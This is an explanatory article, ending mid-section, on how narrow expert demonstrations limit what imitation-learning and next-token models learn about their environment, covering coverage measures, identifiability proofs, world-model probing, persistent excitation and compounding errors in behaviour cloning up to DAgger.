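# How the Narrowness of Expert Demonstrations Shapes What a Model Learns About Its Environment

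## What demonstrations record and what they leave out

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a program on expert demonstrations, which are recordings of someone who already does a task well. The expert can be a person, a group of people or another program, and the learner can be a robot arm, a self-driving car, a chess program or a language model. The demonstrations show the learner good behaviour, so it does not have to discover it by itself. But experts encounter only some of the situations that an environment can produce, and they take only some of the actions available to them. A program trained on their behaviour may copy it very well and still lack basic facts about its environment.

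Suppose a driver records a hundred hours on country roads and never leaves the lane. The camera always films from between the lines, and the steering wheel moves a few degrees at a time. A learner could find out from this recording what the edge of the road looks like from a metre or two away, and that a slight turn to the right brings it slightly closer. It might extend that pattern and expect a harder turn to take the car over the line. From the recording alone, it could only guess what happens next. There may be firm grass, loose gravel or a ditch beyond the paint, and no frame shows a car with two wheels on any of them. The driver's caution is some evidence of danger, but a law-abiding driver would produce the same recording beside a drivable verge. Crash videos or a physics engine could supply some of the missing information.

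Real driving data have much the same gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes three widely used collections, nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM, as almost entirely free of collisions. Crashes are rare, nobody can safely stage them in large numbers, and drivers usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. The collections include some risky moments, but nearly all of them end safely.

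### States, actions and trajectories

A state, $s$, is the situation at one moment. For the car, that means its own position, speed and heading and those of nearby traffic. An action, $a$, is what the actor does in that state, such as turning the wheel by two degrees. The environment then moves to a new state, $s'$, with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. This step is called a transition. A policy is the rule the actor uses to choose actions, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a state can be anything from raw pixels to a symbolic description, and an action can be a motor torque or a high-level decision.

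A trajectory is the whole sequence, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$. Its probability is

$$p(\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

So every recording mixes the actor's choices with the environment's responses. A different driver in the same car would change the $\pi$ terms but not the $P$ terms, which describe the road.

The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy acts. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines it as the probability of each state, averaged over the time steps of an episode. For the careful driver, nearly all of that probability is close to the centre of the lane. For a drunk driver on the same road, it would spread out towards the verge.

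What a demonstration records also depends on its storage format. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists several formats, including pairs of state and action, triples that add the resulting state, and sequences of states with no actions. Santana describes a common preparation step that breaks trajectories into state-action pairs and shuffles them. This removes the link between an action and what followed it. The record also omits the expert's hesitations. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a crossroads, the learner receives "turn right" and nothing about how close the expert came to turning left.

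### Copying actions and predicting tokens

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the recording as a set of worked examples. The program sees a state, gives each available action a probability, and pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the expert's actual choice:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters and $M$ the number of recorded pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives that action a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the average loss. (For continuous actions such as steering angles, squared error often replaces the logarithm.) The average covers only states that the expert visited, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy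 does in the ditch. When the cloned policy drives by itself, its small errors can compound and take it there.

Language models learn in the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token to the text as the transition. With these substitutions, the formula above becomes the standard training objective for next-token prediction, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also explains.

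A text record of events may contain only the expert's actions, or it may also contain the environment's responses. A list of chess moves or street turns contains only actions, so a model that predicts the next entry clones the player or the traveller without ever seeing the board or the city in the text. A log of typed commands and the computer's replies contains both. Predicting every token of that log trains the model on the environment's responses as well as the expert's commands, but only on responses to commands that the expert gave.

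### Predicting the expert and predicting the environment

For robots, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, write this split as an equation. With $C$ for the context, $A$ for the coming actions and $O$ for the coming observations,

$$p(O,A\mid C)=p(A\mid C)\;p(O\mid A,C).$$

The factor $p(A\mid C)$ is the policy, which describes what the demonstrator would do. The factor $p(O\mid A,C)$ describes what the camera would show if the robot carried out actions $A$. A demonstration is a valid example of both, but learning the consequences of actions requires examples of many different actions, and demonstrations contain only the ones the demonstrator chose. A counterfactual action is one that the actor could have taken in a recorded state but did not. Researchers can restore the state and try the action in a simulator, but usually not on a public road.

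A person can know how an expert behaves without knowing the environment the expert acts in, and vice versa. A regular passenger may know that a driver always brakes for the amber light at a certain junction, but not how long the light stays amber. A traffic engineer may know the light's timing to the second without ever having met the driver.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), used this distinction to criticize language models in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, because the next token is the model's own action, not the result of that action. Patel objected that imitating trillions of tokens of internet text must require a model of the world, and that anyone can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton accepted that it would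 answer correctly, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, since the model would not change if the user responded differently.

The distinction is sound, but we cannot infer from it what a trained network contains. Internet text includes many reports of outcomes. Experts also choose actions for their consequences, so a network may predict the choices better if it represents what the choices depend on. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does so.

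### Three ways for data to be narrow

Demonstrations can be narrow because they cover few situations, few actions in each situation, or few kinds of outcome. The lane-keeping driver's recordings are narrow in all three ways, which makes the three easy to confuse.

The range of situations recorded depends on the environment as well as the actor. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never opens doors. It will explore a whole building if the doors are open but get stuck in one room if they are shut.

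A recording can also cover the same situation many times but include almost no variety in the actions taken there. If a commuter always turns left at a junction, hundreds of recorded trips will show nothing about the right turn. Logs from a fixed rule are the extreme case because they contain only one action for each state, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out. *ReSim* (2025), a driving simulation project, attributes part of the weakness of earlier driving models to a shortage of non-expert actions. To collect such actions, the project had a simulated car drive with random steering angles and speeds.

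*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) observes that open robot datasets, even diverse ones, contain mostly successful attempts because their makers curated them for imitation. A dataset could cover a thousand kitchens and contain no dropped cup. This is partly because experts seldom drop cups, but people may also delete failed attempts afterwards, which causes a different problem. If a grasp works seven times in ten from a given state and the curators keep only the successes, the data show it working every time from that state. The learner then has plenty of examples of the grasp but overestimates how reliably it works.

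### Skill, dataset size and randomness

The breadth of a dataset and the skill of its demonstrators are separate properties, but they are easy to treat as opposites because narrow data usually come from skilled actors. The term "data quality" adds to the confusion, since Belkhale and colleagues note that researchers have used it for both the demonstrator's proficiency and the range of states covered.

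*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures skill and breadth separately. It scores skill by the normalised average total reward of the trajectories. The breadth score is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. If 100,000 recorded steps contain 4,000 distinct pairs and the reference contains 10,000, the score is 0.4. The sizes need to match because a longer recording tends to contain more distinct pairs, whoever is acting. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies both scores to scheduling problems, adds that even together they don't show whether the data are dense enough around the states a good policy would visit.

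A larger dataset can cover a wider range of behavior. If an expert takes an unusual turn once in every thousand visits to a junction, a record of 150 visits will probably contain no example of it, and a record of 300,000 will contain about 300. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares datasets of 150 and 300,000 trajectories in a small grid of four rooms, with the source of the expert data held fixed. But if neither the expert nor the environment ever varies, extra recordings from the same starting point add nothing.

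Random play does not guarantee broad data either. A random actor tries every action, but only in the states it reaches. If a door opens only after ten correct moves in a row, with four choices for each move, random play gets through about once in a million attempts. An expert gets through every time, and so records the room behind the door. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a range of datasets from pure expert data to uniform coverage, where coverage means, loosely, how well the data include the situations and actions that matter. Random play can fall far short of uniform coverage.

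All this makes experiments hard to interpret. Comparing expert games with random games changes the skill, situations, actions and outcomes at once, so any difference in the results has several possible causes. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) has a more controlled design. For each robot task, two training sets share the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each adds 1,000 episodes with the failures left in. The added episodes come from an early, more varied version of a robot policy in one set and from the final, narrower version in the other. However, the two versions may differ in skill as well as variety.

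### Learned simulators and by-product world models

People use "world model" for two different things. One is a learned simulator, a network trained explicitly to predict what follows an action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave this idea much of its current influence. They trained a large network to model the environment, and then a small, separate controller that used this model to do the task. A later survey with the same title, *World Models* (2026), explains that such a simulator only has to represent what is sufficient for useful prediction and control.

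The other kind forms as a by-product. A network trained only to predict the next move or token may develop some record of the environment's current state in its activations (the numbers its layers compute and pass on). Nobody designed that record or knows in advance where in the network to look for it.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding whether a network has learned a world model. A simple function, such as a linear one, must map the network's activations to a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the description might be its position on a floor plan. This description must be harder to read from the raw input than from the activations, because otherwise the network may simply be passing along information that was already easy to read. The required output must also not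 already contain the description, since a network trained to report its position has to represent that position.

These criteria cover only the present state, not the results of actions, so a network could meet them and still be useless as a simulator. They are also deliberately based on the network's internals rather than its score. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues see little point in calling that a model of the game.

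### Probes and interventions

The usual instrument for looking inside is a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the activations. Take a network that has learned to clone the lane-keeping driver. A researcher runs it on recorded trips, saves the activations $h$ at one layer, and labels each set with the car's true distance from the road's edge, in bands of 20 centimetres. The researcher then fits

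$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns the scores into a predicted band. The network itself does not change. If the probe does well on trips held back from its training, then the layer contains the distance in a form that a simple function can extract.

A weak result is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe too simple to find it. A good result can be ambiguous too, because a powerful probe may compute the fact from scattered clues. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the standard checks from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random label to each distinct word and trained the same probe to predict those labels. If the probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the network.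 Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which can distinguish real labels from random ones even when the accuracies are close.

Even a probe that passes these checks does not show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used downstream. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to intervene by changing the representation and observing the effect on the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one method that repeatedly trains linear probes and removes whatever they can read, leaving the network with less of that information.

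In the driving case, an experimenter could edit the activations until the probe reads 20 centimetres when the edge is really two metres away. If the network then steers away as if the edge were close, that is good evidence that it uses the distance information. If the steering stays the same, either the network does not rely on that information or the edit missed the copy it uses. Li and colleagues give a real example from Radford and colleagues (2017), whose network had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

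Interventions can mislead too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates them on whether they change the intended property completely and whether they leave other properties unchanged. An edit that damages other information could change the steering for reasons unrelated to the road's edge.

Narrow recordings also limit what the probe can test. If every trip stays near the middle of the lane, the probe has no labelled examples from the verge, so a researcher can't infer from a high score how the network would represent a car that had left the road. Li and colleagues use the term "local world model" for a representation that works only in some of the world's possible states. To find out whether the driving network has one, the researcher would need off-road examples from another source, such as a simulator.

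## What expert data cannot settle about an environment

Suppose a path forks, and an expert walker always goes right and always gets home. The left branch is either a safe footpath or a track that ends in a pit. We can't tell which from recordings of this walker, however many we collect, because the walker never goes left.

### Two environments, one dataset

A short proof turns this example into a general result. Let $P_1$ be the environment with the footpath and $P_2$ the one with the pit. Both start in the same way, and both respond identically to every action that the expert takes in every state that the expert reaches. They may differ anywhere else. For any trajectory the expert can produce, every factor in its probability (the starting state, the expert's choices and the environment's responses) is the same in both environments, so the trajectory is equally likely in both. The probability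 of $N$ independent recordings is a product of $N$ such numbers, and therefore

$$\Pr(D\mid P_1)=\Pr(D\mid P_2)\quad\text{for every dataset } D \text{ of any size.}$$

A learning algorithm that receives only $D$ must behave the same way in both cases. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to the left branch leading to a pit. Its error is $q$ if the branch leads to a footpath and $1-q$ if it leads to a pit, so in at least one case the error is at least $1/2$. A larger network or longer training doesn't change this, because neither adds anything to $D$.

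The proof assumes that the expert would behave the same way in both environments. A walker who goes right because of the pit might sometimes go left without it, and in that case the right turns are evidence of the pit. Suppose a learner believes that the walker knows both branches and would choose left half the time if it were safe. Ten right turns then favour the pit by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, to one. If the learner believes instead that the walker goes right out of habit, the same ten turns favour neither environment. The recordings alone can't show which belief about the walker is correct.

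### Predicting the outcome without looking at the action

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, a paper on robot simulators that introduces a repair method named CureWM, give a recent version of the argument in terms of predictors. Suppose that every recorded context $x$ comes with a single action, $a=\pi(x)$, and that a predictor $f(x,a)$ estimates whether the attempt will succeed. Now define a second predictor that never looks at the action:

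$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x)).$$

The action in every recorded example is $\pi(x)$, so the two predictors make the same predictions and receive the same penalty. At the fork, a simulator that predicts "gets home" whatever the walker does would score as well as one that accounts for the pit.

This holds even for a dataset that includes every possible situation, as long as each one comes with only one action.

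A second proposition in the same appendix covers data in which one context appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its lowest possible average loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per example, which it reaches by predicting 0.5. Using the action can bring the loss on the pair close to zero, as long as the outcomes are consistent and the network can output probabilities near 0 and 1. Training on such pairs therefore penalises a network for ignoring the action.

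Xu and colleagues limit their propositions to a simplified training objective. The first proposition shows that a predictor can fit the data while ignoring the action, but not that trained networks do so. The researchers tested that separately on released robot models.

### How often a demonstrator has to slip

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a mistake at the fork can show where the left branch leads. Suppose the walker goes left in 5% of episodes, independently each time. The chance that 60 episodes contain no left turn is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. If the left branch always has the same outcome, one trip is enough to reveal it. But if it leads to a pit only half the time, 60 episodes include about three trips on average, and an estimate of the pit's probability from three trips has a standard error of 29 percentage points.

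Situations that take several slips to reach are much harder to observe. If the walker reaches some place only after three slips in a row, the chance per episode is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. The chance that 1,000 episodes never include it is

$$(1-0.05^3)^{1000}\approx 0.88.$$

Getting that chance down to 5% would take about 24,000 episodes, and each further slip in the chain multiplies the number of episodes needed by 20. These figures are probably too low, because they treat the slips as independent. Someone competent usually notices the first slip and corrects it, which makes a run of three even rarer.

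### Concentrability

Theorists measure this kind of gap with the concentrability coefficient. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often that pair appears in the data. The coefficient for that policy is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The coefficient is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the data match the policy exactly. If the policy does something ten times as often as the data show it, the coefficient is at least 10. If the policy ever does something that the data never show, the coefficient is infinite. The all-policy version, $C=\max_\pi C^\pi$, is the largest coefficient of any policy we might want to evaluate.

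For one decision at the fork, the values are:

| Data | Coefficient for always going right | Coefficient for always going left | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Left 5% of the time | 1.05 | 20 | 20 |
| Left half the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pure expert data score perfectly for copying the expert but as badly as possible for evaluating a walker who goes left. The even split is the best dataset for evaluating an arbitrary walker but the worst of the three for copying the expert, because half of its examples show actions the expert never takes. The 5% walker's data have a coefficient of 8,000 for a policy that heads straight for the place three slips away.

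The coefficient is a crude measure because it depends only on the worst ratio. With pure expert data, the coefficient is infinite even for a walker who goes left once in a million trips, although not knowing about the left branch could barely change that walker's average result.

A low all-policy coefficient is also hard to achieve. *A Tutorial*, Che's (2025) introduction to this theory, gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable by some policy. Data spread evenly over all of these combinations would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient would grow with the number of positions, and so would the amount of data needed.

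### When narrow data are enough

Evaluating every policy is often unnecessary. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset with rewards to look for the best policy the data can support, rather than just copying the demonstrator. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* analyses offline reinforcement learning using only $C^\star$, the coefficient for the best policy, which equals 1 when the data come from an optimal expert.

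Narrow data have an advantage here. When $C^\star$ is within about $1/N$ of 1, where $N$ is the number of samples, the loss relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. When $C^\star$ is clearly above 1, the guarantee weakens to $1/\sqrt N$, so cutting the loss tenfold takes a hundred times as much data instead of ten times as much. In the simplest case, with one state and several actions, picking the most frequent action can do even better. The expected loss of this rule falls exponentially with $N$ as long as the best action makes up more than half of the data, but the rule fails completely when the share is below half.

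A few stray samples can be worse than none if the learner trusts their averages. The paper gives an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while several inferior actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If someone tried an inferior action once and got lucky, its average in the data is 1, and a learner that picks the highest average will choose it. This can happen even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the dataset. The paper's remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer samples. At the fork, a pessimistic learner sensibly goes right, but it still doesn't know what is on the left and will never use the left branch, even if it is a shortcut.

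### When noisier data do better

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) ask when it is worth having a worse demonstrator in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They assume a finite set of states and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. They prove that if $C^\star$ is exactly 1 and the environment has no helpful structure, no method can improve on behaviour cloning by more than logarithmic factors. The losses come from states that never appear in the dataset, where rewards recorded elsewhere don't help.

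The comparison changes when noise in the expert data covers the states and actions the best policy needs. The worst-case loss of offline reinforcement learning then grows with the square root of the task's length, while the worst-case loss of cloning expert data grows in proportion to the length. If the task is a hundred times as long, the bound rises tenfold for offline reinforcement learning and a hundredfold for cloning. Offline reinforcement learning needs rewards to gain this advantage. A cloner trained on the 5% walker's recordings learns to go left 5% of the time, and more recordings only make it copy that rate more precisely.

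Their experiments support the theory, although the main comparison changes both the algorithm and the data. On three robot manipulation tasks, cloning expert data succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning, reached 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% with an equal amount of noisy-expert data. With the expert data, the same algorithm, carefully tuned, reached only 23.5%, 49.7% and 51.9%, so more than half of the gain on each task came with the change of data.

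The noisy data came from failed attempts by a noisy version of the scripted expert, so the result isn't evidence in favour of random behaviour in general. Offline reinforcement learning also doesn't always outperform cloning. With human expert data on a task where a robot hand opens a door, cloning scored 86.3% and tuned offline reinforcement learning scored 79.1%. With expert data in a large maze, cloning scored about 5% and offline reinforcement learning scored zero. Without tuning, offline reinforcement learning often did no better than cloning even on the manipulation tasks.

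According to Kumar and colleagues, offline reinforcement learning can also do better than cloning, even with near-expert data, when the environment has few critical states. A robot in a wide tunnel can head in many directions and still get through, and offline reinforcement learning can pick this up from the rewards. A cloner ignores rewards, so it tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices throughout the tunnel, although precision matters only at a narrow doorway. The advantage disappears on a cliff edge, where every step is critical.

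### The same problem in control theory

Control engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were trained to imitate drivers. A good controller keeps its system steady, so logs of normal operation contain little of the variation needed to work out how the system responds.

Take a chemical reactor. Let $x_t$ be how far its temperature is from the target, $u_t$ the controller's adjustment to the heating and $w_t$ a random disturbance, with

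$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+b u_t+w_t.$$

An engineer wants to find $a$ and $b$ from the log. But the controller always sets $u_t=-0.5x_t$, and substituting this gives

$$x_{t+1}=(a-0.5b)x_t+w_t.$$

We can learn only the combination $a-0.5b$ from the log. A reactor with $a=1$ and $b=1$ produces the same records as one with $a=2$ and $b=3$, since the combination is 0.5 in both. If someone weakens the controller to $u_t=-0.2x_t$, each deviation in the first reactor shrinks to 80% of its size at the next step, but in the second it grows by 40% each step, so the reactor becomes unstable.

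Unlike the walker, this controller takes many different actions. The trouble is that the action is always the same function of the state, so the recorded pairs $(x_t,u_t)$ all lie on one line. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. It requires the pairs to spread in every direction by at least some fixed amount within every time window of a certain length:

$$\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+T-1}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\u_t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t&u_t\end{pmatrix}\succeq \alpha I,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

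The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures the spread in the least-covered direction, must be at least $\alpha$. Under the fixed controller it is zero. Engineers can fix this by adding small, deliberate variations to $u_t$, which makes control slightly worse during the test. Che describes a loosely similar condition in reinforcement learning, feature coverage, which also sets a minimum for a smallest eigenvalue but averages over the whole dataset.

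The reactor is easier to identify than the fork in one respect. A few small wobbles determine $a$ and $b$, which the engineer can then use to predict the response at temperatures the reactor has never reached. This prediction relies on the engineer's assumption that the system is linear. If the chemistry changes at high temperature, the prediction will be wrong, and the engineer won't be able to tell from a log of small wobbles.

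### When structure fills the gap

The fork proof likewise shows only that the data can't distinguish between two environments if the learner considers both possible. A learner with enough background knowledge may rule one out. Suppose the left branch has red tape across it, and recordings from other forks show people stepping over red tape and falling into pits. A network that uses the same parameters at every fork could then predict the pit without having seen anyone go left at this one. Xu and colleagues qualify their proposition in the same way, noting that shared parameters, regularisation (a training preference for simpler solutions) or related contexts may still support good predictions for unseen actions.

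An environment's structure can also reduce the amount of coverage needed. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any dataset could achieve in a given environment. It is never more than the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be far smaller. An Atari game can show an enormous number of different screens, but its coverability depends on the much smaller number of underlying game states that determine what happens next. The same paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, low coverability lets a learner that can act for itself explore efficiently, even if it doesn't know in advance which data it needs. This result doesn't help a learner with a fixed set of expert recordings, which can't collect new data.

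Che tabulates which structural assumptions make it possible to find a near-optimal policy from a reasonable amount of data. If transitions and rewards are linear in known features, trajectories that cover one good policy are enough. If only the long-run values of policies are linear in those features, feature coverage is not enough. Even all-policy coverage can fail in this case when the data are isolated transitions, though complete trajectories make the problem solvable. Shuffling recordings into separate steps, a common preparation for cloning, can therefore discard information that a different learner would need.

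These positive results concern finding a good policy, which is easier than learning the whole environment. A learner may also generalise incorrectly from expert data. Chess experts never make illegal moves and rarely make terrible ones, so a model trained on their games could treat terrible moves as illegal.

### Agents that must contain a world model

A theorem from Google DeepMind approaches the question from the side of the finished agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. Their agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a gate and then picking up a key, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals is the depth. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ with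 at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible policy would. Anyone who can query this agent with different goals can then estimate every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, with $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501.

The proof recovers the probability of an outcome from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the left branch leads to the pit 30% of the time, and the agent can climb out and try again (the theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other). With its first move, the agent must choose whether to aim for at most $k$ falls in the next 100 left turns or for more than $k$. A nearly optimal agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 10 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 50. Its choice switches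 near $k=30$, and dividing that value by 100 gives approximately the probability of falling. An agent without a good estimate of this probability would choose the wrong goal too often to meet the competence requirement.

Together with the fork argument, this limits what expert data can guarantee. If the pit is certain in one environment and absent in the other, the expert recordings are still the same in both, so training on them produces the same policy. That policy can't place the right bets in both environments, so it lacks the required competence in at least one. Pure expert data can produce a broadly competent agent only if the learner also has structure or other information that rules out one of the two environments.

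The original theorem covers deterministic agents that see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, a much smaller set of goals is enough, each a choice between two sequences. But the goals have to refer to the real state of the environment. If success depends only on what the agent observes, the agent may be able to act optimally without knowing the world behind its observations. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, such an agent doesn't need to know anything about the hidden states.

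Even a competent agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 51 and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.0067, more than six times the probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within the bound. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. However, they trained those agents on random behaviour, so the result doesn't show what expert data would have produced.

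The theorem leaves the question open for agents with narrow goals. The paper also proves that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from the policies of agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. A long task doesn't settle the question either if it is the agent's only task. A clone of the walker may follow a route with hundreds of turns and get home every time, but it never has to choose between different goals. It might still have learned what is on the left, perhaps from other forks, but it doesn't need to know that to complete the route.

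## How small errors grow once the learner leaves the expert's path

No clone copies its expert exactly, and one wrong action can put it in a state that the expert never reached. The recordings contain no example of what to do in that state, so the clone is likely to make another mistake and end up even further from the expert's path. This difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called covariate shift, and in imitation learning the learner's own errors cause it.

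### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem while teaching a van to follow roads. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small neural network that took road images and produced a steering direction. It was trained on images of simulated roads, which took hours to generate and didn't always resemble real ones. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on gentle simulated curves became confused when it met a sharp real one.

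Pomerleau then switched to real driving. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for five minutes, and the network learned to predict the steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau pointed out that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would never be trained on the view from a van that had drifted or on the steering that brings it back.

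Software made up the missing examples by shifting and rotating each image to produce 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to six degrees off course. It also changed the steering direction for each new image, assuming that the right correction would take the van to the point the driver was already steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were new to them.

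The method used two pieces of knowledge that weren't in the recording. It used the camera's geometry to calculate the view from a displaced van, and a simple steering rule in place of the driver's response. Neither showed how the van would handle on grass or gravel.

### Where the quadratic bound comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this kind of error can do. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps (its horizon) and each step costs between 0 and 1. For a car, the cost could be 1 for every step spent off the road. The expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in a state the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the task. Behaviour cloning tries to make $\epsilon$ small.

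Now imagine the expert and the learner starting in the same state, with chance events turning out the same way for both.

1. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state and pay the same cost.
2. The chance that they first part at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, because up to then the learner has been in states that the expert reached.
3. Once they part, $T-t+1$ steps remain, counting the current one. The training error doesn't limit what the learner does in these steps, so in the worst case each one costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert.

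Adding up the possible parting times gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

For a task of 100 steps and an error chance of 0.1% per step, the bound is 10 lost steps. The actual loss depends on what happens after a mistake. If the learner never recovers, it has lost step $t$ whenever it made a mistake at or before $t$, so the average loss is

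$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9.$$

If the learner recovers at once, it loses only the steps on which it makes mistakes, an average of $100\times 0.001=0.1$ steps. The table also shows a learner that needs ten steps, including the mistaken one, to get back on the path.

| After a mistake | Steps lost out of 100 | Steps lost out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
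| Needs ten steps | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |

The three learners would get the same score on held-out expert data. In the 100-step task, the learner that never recovers loses 49 times as much as the one that recovers at once, and its loss nearly quadruples when the task is twice as long.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. One comes from sequence prediction, where a model trains on correct earlier outputs but has to rely on its own when it is used.

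### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) for this problem. It collects the missing examples by letting the learner make mistakes and asking the expert how to respond to them.

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to all the data collected so far.
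4. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can take the controls some of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. But Ross and colleagues say that the version without this help often works best. In their experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* A person supplied the correct actions for the racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied them for *Mario*.

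The analysis uses a different error rate, $\epsilon'$, the chance of disagreeing with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches. A second quantity, $u$, measures how serious one mistake can be. It is the largest increase in total cost from taking one wrong action and then handing control to the expert for the rest of the task. Later papers call $u$ the recoverability parameter.

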